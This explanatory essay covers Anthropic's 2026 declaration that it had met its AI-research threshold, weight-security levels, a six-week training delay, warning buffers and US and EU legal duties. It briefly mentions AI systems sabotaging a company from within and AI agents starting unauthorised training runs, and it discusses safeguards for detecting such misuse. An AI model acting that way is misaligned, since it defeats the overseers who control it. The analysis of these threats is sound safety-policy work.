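In the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported in its prospectus how close it was to the threshold for AI research. It warned in an early amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced in a second, on 10 November, that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports the company's explanation that it had judged by its "overall rate of progress" and by the abilities it expected future models to have, and not by how its current models had performed. The day before that announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no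 contradiction, because the assessment concerned a single model and the announcement concerned where the company's research was heading.

This announcement would have had large consequences under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required at least ASL-4 security once AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress. ASL-4 security was supposed to stop states from stealing the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at about level 4 is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

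Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models and safeguards more thoroughly and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. These steps are useful, but none requires Anthropic to reach a particular level of security by a certain date.

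Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against securing the weights, since better security protects Anthropic's models from theft whatever OpenAI does. The public benefit still depends partly on other companies, because a spy who can't get into Anthropic may steal a similar model from a competitor.

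Two commitments in the policy could still force Anthropic to delay a model. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, in which case it must match them. Neither condition seems to hold, because several companies are close in capability and security is weak across the industry.

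The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's level 3, Faisal writes. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access, which could slow their research.

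Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Anthropic's objection casts doubt on the exact rating more than on the main finding, because the company had already admitted a similar weakness. In its August risk report, it said that sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use chains of unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, was secure enough.

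In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, which may be partly why reviewers put the company just below it. Anthropic argued at the time that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers of automated research came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had named the theft of an automated researcher's weights as the greatest danger. Anthropic's current recommendations also treat theft as a danger of automated research, but its protections do not yet meet those recommendations.

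According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend against state espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

### A six-week delay

A company that can't improve its security fast enough can slow down its models instead. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company's researchers will use the extra weeks to work on better safeguards, and that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not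 satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic also paused the release of new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for its own research, according to EconoTimes (2026).

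In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wants the industry to slow down enough to get through this stage safely.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that the six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect could be this small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. The next training run can use any methods that research finds, so later models may arrive almost as early as they would have without the delay.

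The security staff gain six weeks before the next model's weights exist, which is enough time to remove stray copies or reduce the number of people with access, but not to reach level 4 or 5. Even Dean's crash programme from level 3 to level 5 takes a year, so a delay that fully made up for the missing security would have to last until about the end of 2027, longer than any company is likely to wait alone.

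### How much warning a threshold gives

A company may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. By November METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times, with the company's threshold of 2 near the middle. Anthropic revised its definition in both April and July, and said that the start of runaway progress had "proven difficult to operationalize".

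Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is met only after progress has sped up. OpenAI has two tests for its Critical threshold. The first is whether it has a superhuman AI research scientist. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation used to take 20 weeks, it would now take 4, and after three months OpenAI would be about three generations ahead. Someone who broke in during those months could have stolen any of the models. The test for a superhuman researcher could give an earlier warning, but people may disagree about whether a model passes it.

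A company that recognises a threshold at once will still be too late if the protections take years to build. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer for this reason. The company aimed to design its tests to give a warning while a model still had at most a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. The table shows how much warning time buffers of different sizes would give if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate assumed here for the frontier.

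| Warning needed | Buffer in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 times |
| 1 year | 15 times |
| 3 years | About 3,400 times |
| 5 years | About 760,000 times |

If AI doubled the pace of progress, the original buffer would last only four months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought nobody could yet predict precisely how large one should be. A buffer large enough to cover a three-year security programme would also be impractical, because testing a model with 1/3,400 of its successor's effective compute would reveal very little about whether the successor could do research.

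Starting late also becomes more harmful as research accelerates. If a company doubles its research pace on the day it begins a three-year security programme, and keeps that pace, then by the end of the programme it will have made as much progress as it would have made in six years at the old pace.

### Planning from forecasts

The usual reply is that a company can begin work when it expects a model to reach a threshold, before a test confirms it. All three companies do this to some extent. Anthropic's research threshold can be met by either expecting or observing a doubled pace, so the company could make its November announcement before any single model had qualified. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical ones, which should give it warning before a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI reports adding security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for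 biology. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg Government that by that December OpenAI was planning as though any new model might reach High.

Anthropic goes further by setting dates. Its policy now requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable, and it reports whether it meets them. It had started its moonshot security projects by April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal team and tools that could match all the outside participants in its bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards. It finished in October.

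A date has a clear advantage over a capability threshold because outsiders can check it. They can't easily check whether Anthropic's research has doubled in pace, because the company removed most of the best evidence from METR's published assessment. But the roadmap's goals are not binding, and Anthropic promises only to try not to lower a goal simply because it is failing to meet it.

Forecasts can also be wrong, as the 12-year gap between Legg's and Erdil's dates suggests. Even an early forecast doesn't guarantee early action. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. If it had started a three-year programme to reach level 4 that month, the programme would still have had almost a year left when Anthropic declared the threshold met.

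A company can cut staff access, limit how fast data leaves its buildings, postpone a training run or withhold a release within days or weeks, so it can wait for a test result before doing any of these. Measures that take years need a fixed date based on forecasts. The safety policies would be more useful if they set both a threshold for putting the strictest rules into effect and a much earlier date by which the company must be ready to do so.

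### Proposals and legal duties

Some researchers have suggested broader protection than the companies' own policies provide. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do or greatly accelerate AI research:

1. The company's staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models.
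2. It should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
4. It should prevent people and AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing critical AI software once rapid autonomous progress to catastrophic abilities becomes possible.

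"Software" is broader than "weights" and could include training code and the tools that automated researchers use. The condition is also easier to meet than Anthropic's, because a company would have to act once rapid progress became possible, rather than once its pace had doubled. But at that point the company could still be years away from security that can stop state attackers. Telling the government early might help, because officials would have more reason to assist with security if they knew the company's private estimate of its research speed-up.

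American federal law sets no security standard for weights or training methods. Amodei's outline for federal legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. It has no separate part on security, though a risk assessment could include it. The evaluators would have access similar to employees', so the companies would have to screen them as carefully as their own staff.

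California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The law lets each company choose its level of protection, so a developer could comply while securing its weights at security level 3, as long as it said so openly.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to name the attackers their security should stop, including at least outsiders without state backing and insiders, and to choose protections that match. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices fit both the code and the California law.

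The European code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This follows the argument that ordinary models age quickly. Open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones, so a company might have to protect a typical model for less than a year. The comparison is harder for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because an open-weight model could overtake it in general ability and still be worse at breaking into computers.

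Neither law sets a standard for guarding training methods. The main legal pressure to protect them comes from trade-secret law, under which American prosecutors brought the case against Linwei Ding. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that lets its methods circulate freely risks losing its right to sue a thief. That gives companies a good reason to use confidentiality agreements and restrict access, but no reason to spend billions of dollars to keep out a foreign spy agency that American courts cannot punish.
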